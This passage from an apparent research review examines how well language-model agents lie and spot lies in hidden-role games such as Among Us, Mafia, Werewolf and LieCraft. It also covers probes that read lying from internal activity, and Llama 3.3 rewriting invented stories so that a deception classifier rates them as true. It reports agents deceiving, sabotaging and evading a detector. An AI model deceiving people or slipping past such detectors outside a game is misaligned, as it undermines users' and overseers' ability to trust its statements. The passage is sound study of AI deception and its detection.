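Cross-play introduces another confound, because four copies of Grok might vote out the fifth player for writing differently. The next experiment tested this by putting four Groks in a game with one Claude Haiku 3 and telling them there was a 50% chance that the game had no Parsnip. The Groks eliminated Haiku in 23 of 50 games when it was the Parsnip, and in 5 of 50 when it was an honest Carrot. They never eliminated another Grok in the games without a Parsnip. This suggests the Groks were somewhat biased against the outsider, but the bias accounts for only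 a small part of their success.

A few games with a stronger model show how much a detection score depends on who is lying. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing the Parsnip, survived all ten games against Grok, the best detector in the tournament, and won another ten out of ten after a rule change. It won five of nine games against copies of itself, so self-play alone would have made it look like a mediocre liar, as with GPT-5-mini.

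### Separate ratings in Among Us

The largest attempt to rate the two skills separately is by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso. They ran 2,054 games of Among Us with five Crewmates and two Impostors, and filled each seat at random from 18 models. Every model has two ratings, Deception Elo for its games as an Impostor and Detection Elo for its games as a Crewmate. Elo is the system that ranks chess players. An Impostor with rating *R*<sub>i</sub> who faces Crewmates with average rating *R*<sub>c</sub> has an expected chance of winning of

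*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>c</sub> − *R*<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>)

Every agent starts with a rating of 1500. After each game, its rating changes by 32 × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *E* is the agent's expected probability of winning. An Impostor rated 1700 facing Crewmates who average 1500 should win 76% of the time, so it gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't.

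Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the other models, but small models without reasoning training had about the same Detection Elo as the leading ones. The reported gap between deception and detection is based on this contrast. Different models played in the same games, which avoids the self-play problem, and 18 models are a far better basis for a trend than three.

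But the deception and detection ratings are not on the same scale, because each game has two Impostors and five Crewmates. Suppose that a side is as strong as the average of its members, and that one model is 200 points better than the others in both roles. It would raise its side's average by 100 points as an Impostor but only 40 as a Crewmate. Its side would then win about 64% of games when it is an Impostor and 56% when it is a Crewmate, so its deception rating would be higher. Strong models would therefore seem to specialise in deception even if they were equally good at both. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compared the ratings against a line on which one point of deception equals one point of detection, and most reasoning models lay on the deception side. Team size alone could produce part of that result.

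The problem should be smaller in their 400 games between just two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4. Llama did better as an Impostor and Phi-4 did better as a Crewmate. This fits their conclusion, although the two models come from different companies and differ in more than size.

Both sets of games share the outcome confounding described earlier, because the ratings are based on wins and Impostors can win just by lasting until the 50-step limit. Mirakhor found that ratings of this kind track the Crewmates' detection but do not measure the Impostors' deception at all. If so, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Deception Elo is the less trustworthy of the two ratings.

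The two-model games measured deception more directly, by having GPT-4o-mini score every output for lying and deception. Crewmates almost never lied by this standard, whereas Villagers in WOLF labelled most of their own statements deceptive. Crewmates and Villagers have the same reasons to be honest, so the difference probably comes from who does the labelling.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On the Among Us games, a probe trained on unrelated examples of honesty and dishonesty reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. The listeners in WOLF scored less than 0.6. The comparison is loose because the deception label in Among Us nearly coincides with being an Impostor, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that a probe might detect the role instead of the lie. Still, it suggests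 that when a peer misses a lie, the lie may have left a trace in the liar's internal activity that was missing from what the peer could read.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how well weaker models can supervise stronger ones, also scored the two sides separately, using Mafia games with five villagers and one mafioso. Skill in both roles rose roughly in line with a model's general Elo rating, a measure of overall ability. This contradicts the flat detection ratings in Among Us. Mafia is probably the better test of detection, because its villagers can win only through their votes.

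### Holding one side fixed

Another solution is to keep the listener the same and change only the speakers. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used one outside detector to guess who the mafia were in 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o agents and 28 played by people. The detector did worse on the GPT-4o games. Since it was the same throughout, the difference must come from the transcripts.

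A detector's accuracy still depends on the villagers as well as the mafia, because it has to tell them apart. It can fail because the mafia lie well or because the villagers also sound suspicious. Human players differ in how they talk, while in the 35 GPT-4o games both sides talk like the same model. Putting human villagers and GPT-4o mafia in the same game would help separate the two explanations.

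Costa and Vicente separate the skills most fully. In their Mini-Mafia tournament, every model plays every role, including the detective, who knows the truth and has to convince others of it. Most other studies count this skill as part of detection. Ten models can fill the roles of mafioso, detective and villager in 1,000 combinations, and the formula described earlier predicts the results for all of them from just 30 numbers, three for each model. On games held back from the fitting, its prediction error, measured by the Brier score, was 76.6% lower than a random baseline's.

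The models' ranks don't match their reputations. Grok 3 Mini was the strongest detector and GPT-5 Mini the best at disclosing the truth, both ahead of DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest detector and did little better than chance. A model's general ability therefore does not reliably predict how well it judges between two accounts.

Their formula may also explain GPT-4o's strange votes in The Traitors. The villager's skill *v* multiplies the difference between the mafioso's skill at deception and the detective's at disclosure. Raising *v* from 0.5 to 2 cuts the mafia's win rate from 38% to 12% when the detective is better by one unit, but raises it from 62% to 88% when the mafioso is better by one unit. So *v* measures how strongly a villager responds to what it hears, and a responsive villager does worse than chance if the liar argues better. A villager with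 *v* = 0 ignores both speakers and stays at chance. By this reasoning, we would expect votes far worse than random from attentive listeners who hear a strong case from the liars and a weak one from everyone else. The Traitors had no Seer or detective to make the honest case.

In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) built a new game to score lying and lie detection separately. They argue that models may have learned strategies for Among Us or Avalon from online guides, in which case a win would show memory more than skill. In LieCraft, five players begin each mission by secretly choosing to be Cooperators or Defectors, and Defectors learn who else has defected. Everyone then plays action cards that help or harm the mission, and the players see the shuffled cards but not who played them. Harmful cards can also come from bad luck, which makes Defectors harder to detect. Even five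 Cooperators playing as well as possible have about a 9% chance of producing as many harmful cards as one Defector needs for a sabotage.

At the end of a mission, the players may accuse someone, but only the Cooperators' votes count, so liars can't gain an advantage by voting as a bloc, as they could in The Traitors. Olson and colleagues tested 12 models and gave each one separate scores for how often it chose to defect, how well it deceived and how accurately it accused.

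Letting the players choose their roles also makes accuracy harder to compare. A Cooperator guessing at random among the four other players has a 25% chance of naming a Defector if there is one, and a 50% chance if there are two. A model whose fellow players often choose to be Defectors will therefore look like a better detector, unless researchers account for the number of Defectors in each game.

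## How good are the agents' lies?

Showing that agents lie well requires measuring how often they deceive, whether other players believe them, and whether deceiving helps them win. Most experiments measured only one or two of these, but an agent can deceive often without being believed, or be believed and still lose the game.

### How often agents deceive

Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which players made 34,882 usable statements in meetings. Google's Gemini sorted the statements by deceptive strategy and labelled 91.2% as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment. The remaining 6% were garbled or missing. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini's labels matched those of human coders 86% of the time, while two human coders' labels matched each other 73% of the time.

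These figures don't show that nine in ten statements were deceptive, because the published coding scheme has no label for an honest statement. In a separate analysis of the same games, about 98% of statements were directives, such as a suggestion to check a certain room next. A Crewmate who makes such a suggestion deceives nobody, but the closest available label is equivocation. The games are still good evidence that outright falsehoods were rare.

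Equivocation also rose with the number of ejections in a game (correlation 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger cite this as evidence that the deception was defensive. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind.

Olson and colleagues also found few falsehoods in LieCraft, the card game in which players choose whether to be Cooperators or Defectors. They had GPT-4o classify what Defectors said before the accusation vote. False statements made up none of the successful deception by ten of the 12 models, and at most 9% for the other two. Most Defectors steered the discussion or shifted blame. Falsehoods are easy to avoid in LieCraft because nobody sees who played which card and Defectors seldom have to account for their moves.

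An Impostor in Among Us can't be vague as easily when someone asks where it was. In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor's version of the game, 17.8% of Impostors' meeting statements contained a deceptive alibi. The share rose to 54.6% when the software screened each statement and made the agent try again if it had incriminated itself or claimed something impossible. How often the same models appear to lie can therefore depend on how much help the software gives them.

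### Whether other players believe them

Before and after each discussion, Mirakhor privately asked every player how likely each of the others was to be an Impostor and how it intended to vote. For the 11 open-weight models, Mirakhor also asked whether a given player was the Impostor and recorded the probabilities the model gave "Yes" and "No" as its next word. In games between different models, both kinds of estimate were well calibrated. Among players to whom Crewmates gave a 70% chance of being an Impostor, about 70% were.

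An Impostor's score for deception is the average fall in the Crewmates' suspicion of it:

Δ*S* = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

Suppose Ben is an Impostor, and three Crewmates put the chance that he is one at 30%, 40% and 50% before the discussion and at 40%, 50% and 75% after it. Average suspicion has risen from 40% to 55%, so Ben scores −0.15. A positive score would mean that average suspicion had fallen.

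Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models from seven families. The models' average scores in self-play ranged from −0.005 for a small distilled version of DeepSeek R1 to −0.167 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Mirakhor concludes that Impostors win "without ever successfully deceiving anyone".

That conclusion is too strong because the scores are averages over many meetings. The DeepSeek model's scores averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.150, so its Impostors must have lowered suspicion in many of their 311 recorded appearances.

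A negative score also doesn't show that the lie failed. If a Crewmate tells the meeting that they saw Ben use a vent, suspicion of Ben will rise whatever Ben says. A good lie might limit the rise to 15 points instead of 40, but Ben would still score −0.15. Replaying the meeting with Ben silent would show how much the lie reduced suspicion.

The listeners affect the score too. In the published self-play figures, models whose Crewmates judged roles more accurately also had Impostors who attracted more suspicion, with a correlation of about 0.75 across the 21 models. We would expect this when every liar faces copies of itself. AmongUs-X also gave listeners unusual help by checking claims about locations against the game's records and flagging lies to them in their prompts. It also helped Impostors, for example by giving them a choice of three cover stories. The scores are therefore a poor guide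 to how well agents lie or spot lies on their own.

### Comparisons with human liars

Kao and colleagues found more skill in the agents' lies when they compared how GPT-4o and people play Mafia. Each GPT-4o game had ten agents, two of them mafia, who could speak whenever they chose during days that lasted two and a half minutes. The human games came from an existing collection of games between paid online participants. GPT-4 Turbo read every transcript up to the end of a given day, with the roles of exiled players removed, and named two suspects. The table gives the share of transcripts in which at least one suspect was mafia, with the number of transcripts in brackets.

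| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (35) | 46% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51% (35) | 57% (28) |
| Day 3 | 69% (32) | 74% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78% (9) | 63% (8) |
| All days | 52% (111) | 59% (87) |

The detector correctly named both mafia players in 8% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 13% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people do, whatever the day of the game, but the result reverses on day 4, which few games reached.

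They also report no significance test. The overall difference is about 6 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 7 points even if all 198 transcripts were independent. The transcripts are not independent, because the same game appears once for each day it lasted. Some of the difference also comes from the human games having slightly fewer players, which raises the success rate of random guesses from 38% to 40%.

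The experiment is weak evidence that GPT-4o hides better than people, because the GPT-4o transcripts were much longer. An average GPT-4o game ran to about 29,500 words and an average human game to about 430. Kao and colleagues considered whether the length had confused the detector, and rejected this because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But accuracy should rise anyway, because the mafia kill a bystander every night and the list of suspects shrinks. Someone who guessed two of the ten players at random would find at least one mafia member 38% of the time. After three nights, they could rule out the three victims and would succeed 52% of the time.

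In October 2026, a larger, preregistered experiment found that a language model was clearly better than people at deception, but only at one kind. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that separated true personal stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy. They then gave human volunteers and Llama 3.3 stories that the classifier had labeled correctly and confidently. Each had up to ten attempts per story to change the label by rewriting the story without changing its meaning, and saw the new label after every attempt.

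| Share of stories that changed the verdict | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented story made to pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| True story made to pass as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People changed their wording in opposite directions depending on the goal. Llama made much the same changes for either goal, and those changes led the classifier to rate any story as more truthful. Pfründer and colleagues infer that the model lacks a working concept of how deceptive text reads, possibly because its training rewarded honest and helpful text.

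They also asked Llama for a plain paraphrase, with no mention of deception. These paraphrases got 35.4% of the invented stories past the classifier, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when they told Llama the goal. About two-thirds of its first-attempt success may therefore have come from rewriting alone.

This suggests that a model can be hard to catch without being a skilled deceiver, because its ordinary prose already sounds sincere. But the experiment used only one classifier, and a written story is easier to defend than a claim in a game. The classifier could not ask a follow-up question or compare the story with what someone else had seen.

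### Agents that give themselves away

Sounding sincere doesn't help an agent that reveals its own secret. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) found this problem in Secret Hitler, a board game about a fictional parliament. In the five-player version, three Liberals play against a Fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, a President nominates a Chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If they are elected, the President draws three policy cards, secretly discards one, and passes the other two to the Chancellor, who enacts one. If the policy is fascist, either of them can claim the cards left no other choice. The fascist side wins by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected Chancellor after three have been enacted.

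Bauer tested five open-weight models, each playing with four scripted players. After every round, Llama 3.3 70B guessed the tested model's role from the messages and actions so far. The deception counted as successful if the guess was "liberal" or "unknown", and as half successful if the guess confused the Fascist with Hitler. Deception succeeded less often as games went on, and the models trained to reason were worse at it than the others, although they won more games.

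The main reason seems to be that their private reasoning sometimes appeared in the public chat. This happened most with Qwen 3 32B, either because the software included the reasoning by mistake or because the text was cut off before the marker that ends the reasoning. Such a leak ruins the deception, but it is largely a software fault and so is weak evidence of how convincing the lie would otherwise have been. The scoring also favours models that say little, since "unknown" counts as a success.

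Some agents give themselves away without any software fault. Olson and colleagues found that models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled with LieCraft and sometimes shouted "I AM A DEFECTOR!" at the other players. Mirakhor reports that Impostors in an earlier version of the Among Us software confessed to kills or mentioned their locations. AmongUs-X screens statements partly to stop this.

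A change in persuasive style may be a subtler giveaway. As a Fascist, Llama 3.3 70B tended to build alliances and pay compliments, while as a Liberal it appealed to evidence and logic. Expert human players showed no significant difference in persuasive style between the two kinds of role. However, Bauer used a language model to label the persuasion techniques, and its labels matched those of human annotators poorly. The Llama comparison also used about 30 categories and the human one only six, which could hide differences between the humans' play in each role.

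### Whether deception wins games

Milkowski and Weninger recorded almost the same mix of strategies in won and lost games. Equivocation made up 93.4% of labels in won games and 90.5% in lost ones, while falsification made up 1.7% and 2.3%. If the mix had nothing to do with the result, a difference at least this large would arise 22% of the time (*p* = .22).

This result does not prove that lying is useless, and neither does the finding that the amount of deception did not predict the winner. Both tests treat a clever alibi and a feeble one as equal. If most statements labelled equivocation were ordinary suggestions, the tests also mostly compared one kind of ordinary talk with another. The number of Impostors mattered far more to who won than anything the players said.

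Mirakhor argues against ratings based on wins by comparing them with the players' reported beliefs. In games between different models, a model's rating as a Crewmate correlated at 0.81 with how accurately it judged roles, but its rating as an Impostor correlated at only 0.22 with its deception score. Two other rating methods, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, gave Impostor correlations of 0.19 and 0.17.

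The rules explain much of this difference, because Impostors can win without changing anyone's mind. Crewmates' wins depended mostly on identifying an Impostor and voting together, so a high win rate is a sign of good detection. Impostors' success depended heavily on having a partner. In self-play, Crewmates won about 93% of games against one Impostor. Against two, they won 46% of games with four Crewmates and 65% with five.

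With 20 models, the correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.60. The correlation could also be low because the change in suspicion is a poor measure of lying. Mirakhor has good grounds for doubting that Impostor ratings measure deception, but hasn't shown that deception plays no part in winning.

In Secret Hitler, the five models won between 80% and 97% of games as Hitler but only between 24% and 59% as the Fascist, though both roles require concealment. Bauer explains that Hitler's best strategy is to act like the most agreeable Liberal at the table, which suits models trained to be helpful. The Fascist has to manipulate the government more actively.

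Neither result is strong evidence about persuasion, because the scripted opponents chose and voted using a reputation score based on each player's past actions, such as the policies it had enacted. How well the model lied in conversation would therefore not have affected their decisions. A language model wrote the opponents' chat messages to keep the conversation natural.

Bauer also treats short games as a sign that the models failed to sustain deception. The models' games lasted about 8 rounds on average, while games between expert human players lasted 12.9. But the human games mostly had seven players and no scripted ones, so failed deception may not be the cause of the difference.

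In LieCraft, concealment counts towards the result directly. A Defector gets the sabotage bonus only if the Cooperators fail to agree on accusing a Defector. The three scores that Olson and colleagues gave each model ranked the models differently:

- **Willingness:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to be a Defector 5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%.
- **Effectiveness:** Claude's sabotage succeeded most often, and it won nearly half of its games as a Defector.
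- **Detection:** Gemini scored highest, under a scheme that gave more credit for finding a Defector when there were few.

Across the 12 models, those that deceived more effectively also tended to detect deception better. This is the opposite of what Curvo found with GPT-4o in The Traitors. Claude's first place is based on little evidence, though. Each model chose a role at least 900 times, so at a rate of 5%, Claude may have defected only about 45 times. Nearly all of those defections came in a fantasy setting and in a crime setting where the researchers had reversed the ethical roles. Claude may have been effective partly because it was selective about when to defect.

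Agents can also become more willing to deceive but less effective. Olson and colleagues tested versions of the open-weight models that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests. These versions chose to defect more often, especially those from the Gemma and DeepSeek families, and used more false statements and omissions, but they were worse at achieving their goals.

### Why the studies disagree

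Some games give players more evidence against a lie than others. In Mafia, players have little evidence except talk and votes, so a fluent speaker is hard to contradict. In Among Us, an alibi can contradict what another player saw, and the software in AmongUs-X points out some of these contradictions. GPT-4o's good results came from Mafia and The Traitors, where players rely mostly on talk and votes.

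The same performance can count as a success or a failure, depending on the measure. Suppose that before a meeting nobody has any evidence, and every player gives each of the others, including Ben, a 10% chance of being an Impostor. By the end, suspicion of everyone has risen equally, to 20%. A detector that must pick out the liar, as in the Mafia experiment, could only guess, so Ben has hidden perfectly by that measure, but Mirakhor's measure would give him a score of −0.10.

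Most of the models are also old. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and the Llama 3.3 that outdid people at disguising invented stories all date from 2024. The models in LieCraft and Secret Hitler come from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Those models' accidental confessions and GPT-4o's high marks may be poor evidence about current agents.

Only Mirakhor tested much more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones. Among these three, GPT-5.4 looks most like a capable liar. Its Impostors raised suspicion of themselves by only 0.020 on average, compared with 0.129 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models' Crewmates judged roles about equally well. That result comes from 60 games of self-play. Mirakhor left GPT-5.4 out of the games between different models because of the cost, so the study doesn't show whether it could deceive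 other models.

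## Why agents miss their peers' lies

An agent can miss a lie even when the liar has little skill. The agent may lack the facts that would expose the lie, the wording may give no reliable sign of it, or the agent may have good evidence and fail to use it. A better model would help mainly in the last case. Researchers have proposed six explanations, and several could be true at once.

### The liar knows more than the listener

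A listener in a hidden-role game has to infer what the liars already know, and how much it can work out depends on how differently liars and honest players behave. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this exact:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often liars produce a piece of evidence than honest agents do. Suppose one of five agents is a liar. Each honest agent starts by giving each of the other four a 25% chance of being the liar, which is odds of 1 to 3. If liars dodge questions twice as often as honest agents, the likelihood ratio is 2, and when one of the four dodges a question, the odds that it is the liar rise to 2 to 3, a 40% chance. Three independent cues of this strength would multiply the original odds by eight, giving 8 to 3, or 73%.

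Cues from one conversation are rarely independent, though. An honest player with a vague style may dodge three questions in a row, and a listener who counts this as three separate cues will become far too confident that the player is lying.

If a liar behaves exactly like an honest player, that behavior has a likelihood ratio of 1. The chance that the player is a liar then stays at 25%, however long the conversation lasts and however clever the listener is.

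Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that without a detective, the citizens can do no better than eliminate a random player each day. The mafia can perfectly mimic whatever method the citizens follow, so the method will pick out mafia members no more often than chance. The citizens can hold a fair lottery by having everyone announce a number at the same moment and using the total to decide who leaves.

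In the eight-player Werewolf game described earlier, the Village would win about 23% of games if the Seer and the Doctor had no powers and the group exiled a random player every day. The Village won about 71% of the ordinary games that Fauchard and colleagues ran, in which both roles had their powers.

Braverman and colleagues also calculated how large a mafia must be to have a reasonable chance of winning. Without a detective, the mafia needs to grow only with the square root of the population, so a town 100 times larger needs a mafia ten times larger. With a single detective, the mafia must grow in proportion to the town, but this result assumes that citizens can vote anonymously and exchange private messages. In most experiments with agents, the discussion is public, so a Seer who shares a finding also becomes a target.

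GPT-4o's honest players in The Traitors voted far worse than chance. Missing information alone cannot explain this, because listeners who only lacked information would do about as well as chance against liars who mimic honest players well.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested whether a listening agent has more information than it reports, using three open-weight models. One of the games was The Chameleon, in which every player except the Chameleon knows a secret word, each player gives a one-word clue, and the group votes on who the Chameleon is. The researchers trained probes to identify the Chameleon from a model's internal activity just before it acted. The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers when it was asked directly.

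The listeners therefore had useful information that they did not report. But the probes had an advantage because Sobotka and colleagues trained them on games in which the Chameleon's identity was known. The models had no such training and may have been unable to identify which of their internal signals mattered.

The models also used their information poorly in the other games, which included poker and repeated two-player games. In the repeated games, they gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds, and their updates drifted further from Bayes' rule as play went on. Sobotka and colleagues calculate that the agents could have earned more in about 95% of games by acting optimally on the beliefs the probes decoded. Adding those beliefs to the prompt did not consistently raise their earnings, so part of the difficulty is turning a belief into a good action.

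### Words contain few signs of lying

Even a listener who reasons perfectly needs cues that differ between lies and truths. In one of the Mafia games run by Kao and colleagues, an agent grew suspicious of a player for repeating other people's questions and adding nothing new. Honest players with no information do the same, so this behavior is probably about as common among honest players as among liars.

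People also find lies hard to spot. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

A typical judge calls 47% of lies deceptive, but also 39% of truths, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A listener who thinks there is a 25% chance that a statement is a lie should raise that estimate only to 29% after such a judge calls it a lie.

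People seem to miss lies mainly because the lies themselves are hard to detect, since almost everyone does equally badly. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) note that accuracy varies little between settings and that individuals barely differ in ability. Bond and DePaulo analyzed individual scores, as Science News reported in *Lie Defectives*. The best person scored about 75%, no more than the luckiest guesser would have, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

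Software does better, but its accuracy seems to have stopped improving. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to classify human statements as true or false from their words alone. The 3,653 classifiers they pooled averaged 74.4% accuracy when half of the statements were lies. Trained people coding statements by hand reach about 70%, and interviews designed to make lying mentally harder reach about 71%. Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%.

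Newer methods have barely raised this ceiling. Language models fine-tuned for the task beat simple statistical classifiers by 3.5 percentage points, while large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted, did 1.2 points worse than those classifiers. Like the prompted models, most agents in hidden-role games have not been trained on examples of lies.

An accuracy of 74.4% would still be of limited use to an agent whose peers are mostly honest. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies and the classifier were equally accurate on lies and truths, it would catch about 74 lies and wrongly flag about 230 truths. About three in four of its accusations would be false.

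Even 74.4% may be too high. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points when researchers tested classifiers on a different dataset, and some earlier classifiers did no better than chance on a new kind of lie. Only about 12% of the reports used fully verifiable statements. About a quarter used the same collection of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a classifier could score well by recognising where a review came from.

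The review covers only human lies, so the upper limit on detecting agents' lies could be higher or lower. The experiment in which Llama 3.3 rewrote invented stories to pass as true suggests it may be lower, at least for polished text.

However, weak cues cannot explain all the failures in hidden-role games. Grok 4.1 Fast was far better at finding the liar than the other models in the *Carrot-Parsnip* tournament. If the players' words contained almost no signs of lying, all models should detect liars about equally badly, as people do. Players can also compare a statement with earlier statements, votes and events, which someone judging a single hotel review cannot do.

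### A habit of believing others

Levine (2014) argues in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* that people normally believe what they hear, and that the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them unless something triggers suspicion. According to the theory, people are also honest unless they have a reason to lie. In an online summary, Levine argues that believing others by default is useful because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time.

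If one statement in 20 is a lie, a listener who believes every statement will be right 95% of the time, while one who tries to spot the lies, with the success rates Bond and DePaulo found, would be right only 60% of the time. Most laboratory tests use equal numbers of lies and truths, which makes believing everything look less accurate than it usually is. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind.

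Truth bias is people's related but weaker tendency to call a statement true even when they are actively judging it. Levine found it in an early experiment even among people the researchers had made suspicious. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares truth-default theory with a rival theory, which holds that people reason in a roughly Bayesian way from the information they have. The two theories propose different mechanisms but often predict the same behaviour.

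Early language models judged statements truthful more often than people did. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgements. People judged 59–64% of statements truthful, depending on the prompt, while the models judged 67–99% truthful. With a neutral prompt, GPT-3.5 judged almost every statement truthful and detected about 1% of lies. When the prompt revealed that half of the statements were lies, GPT-3.5 detected 45% of the lies.

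Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, ran similar tests on eight models with 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The reasoning models in their main comparison called 59% of reviews truthful on average, and the non-reasoning models 71%. Individual models differed by much more than these two averages. With a neutral prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 called 94.5% of the reviews truthful and was right 54.5% of the time, so it caught only 10 of the 100 fakes. OpenAI's o3 caught 59.

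When given a hint that a review might be deceptive, o3 caught more fakes, 75 in all, with almost no loss of accuracy on genuine reviews. The same hint barely reduced GPT-4.1's tendency to accept reviews as genuine. Some models can therefore spot fakes but do so only when prompted, while others need more than a warning.

Truth bias, which predicts that agents will accuse too rarely, does not match the results in WOLF. Listeners there knew that liars were present and judged 53% of statements deceptive, but they suspected the wrong ones. Truth bias better explains the behavior of agents that nobody has warned, such as the listeners in Anthropic's lie-detection test.

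An August 2026 experiment shows that a change in suspicion can do little on its own. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, built detectors around seven theories of deception, including truth-default theory. Four language models judged 700 statements from five datasets. Each model read a summary of a theory's principles, and in half of the runs it could also consult passages from the theory's main publications. Accuracy was about 54.5% with or without the passages.

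The choice of theory strongly affected how trusting the models were. They called 88% of statements truthful with truth-default theory, but only 32% with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others could check. Accuracy varied much less, from 51% to 59%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories changed how the models decided when they lacked good evidence, but did not give them better evidence.

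The averages hide large differences between datasets. In interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. Since 30% is far below chance, some theories directed the models to cues that suggested the opposite of the truth. Accuracy varied much less between theories for opinions about friends and for transcripts of court trials. A rule that helps an agent detect lies in one kind of conversation may therefore lead it to do worse than guessing in another.

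### Little practice with hostile speakers

Anthropic's explanation is that models have encountered few dishonest speakers. Developers mostly test them on following instructions, whereas people learn whom to trust through long experience with others who mislead them.

If this explanation is right, models should detect lies worst when nobody tells them to be careful, and practice with dishonest speakers should help. The results for o3 fit the first prediction. Testing the second would require training copies of one model with and without such practice, then comparing how well they detect lies. Anthropic's tests compared finished models, which differ in many other ways.

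Barkett and colleagues suggest a related cause, sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Earlier research found that sycophancy arises partly because people prefer agreeable answers when they rate a model's output during training. Barkett and colleagues suspect a link to truth bias because several models accepted genuine reviews but missed most of the fakes. Their experiment is weak evidence of this link, because the user never claimed that a review was genuine. A model that called a review fake contradicted only the review's writer, who was not part of the conversation.

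Models may also acquire truth bias before instruction training. Markowitz and Hancock suggest that they pick it up during pretraining on human writing, most of which is presumably sincere. Sobotka and colleagues found broadly similar results in models without instruction training, including the gap between what probes could decode and what the models reported. Instruction training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of that gap, though it could still make models more trusting.

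Practice that only made agents more suspicious could also make them more likely to ignore a colleague who knows the decisive fact. Anthropic measured this opposite failure by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual members held showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, but groups running other Claude models did so in only 17–36%.

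An agent with a decisive fact looks much like a liar, because it contradicts what everyone else seems to know. But some failures were the fault of the agents with the decisive facts rather than the listeners, because those agents never mentioned the facts or gave in too easily.

### Trusting the speaker over the evidence

A listener may also judge a claim by who makes it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, tested this with 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, taken from 200 games of seven-player Werewolf. For each message, a model took the place of a surviving Village player and read the game up to that point.

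Yang and colleagues tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, some of which differed only in whether reasoning was switched on. Each model first rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly Village) to +3 (strongly Werewolf). It then read the message and reported how far its view of each had moved, also from −3 to +3.

Direct accusations raised suspicion of the accused even when they came from Werewolves. Suspicion rose by an average of 0.98 after an accusation by a Village player and 0.74 after one by a Werewolf. The models also became less suspicious of the accuser, by 0.51 for Village players and 0.34 for Werewolves. Accusing someone therefore usually helped a Werewolf both by harming a rival and by making the Werewolf look more honest.

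The effect depended heavily on how much the model already trusted the accuser. The table shows how much suspicion of the accused changed, on average, after a message from a Werewolf, for the smallest and largest open-weight models and for six leading closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| View of the accuser | Up to 4 billion parameters | 30 billion or more | Leading closed models |
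|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.72 | +1.00 | +0.81 |
| Neutral | +0.50 | +0.60 | +0.05 |
| Distrusted | +0.30 | −0.12 | −0.62 |

The smallest models became more suspicious of an accused player even when they distrusted the accuser. When the closed models suspected that the accuser was a Werewolf, they instead took the accusation as a sign that the accused player was honest. But they still went along with accusations from Werewolves they trusted.

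Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to consider that a trusted accuser may be mistaken or lying. Their main evidence is that the open-weight models moved almost equally for trusted Village players (0.94) and trusted Werewolves (0.96). But a careful listener could also respond equally to both. Suppose Eli is equally sure that Dev and Ben are on the Village team, and both make the same accusation against Cleo. Eli made a mistake earlier by trusting Ben, but because it cannot see that Ben is a Werewolf, it has no reason to treat the two accusations differently.

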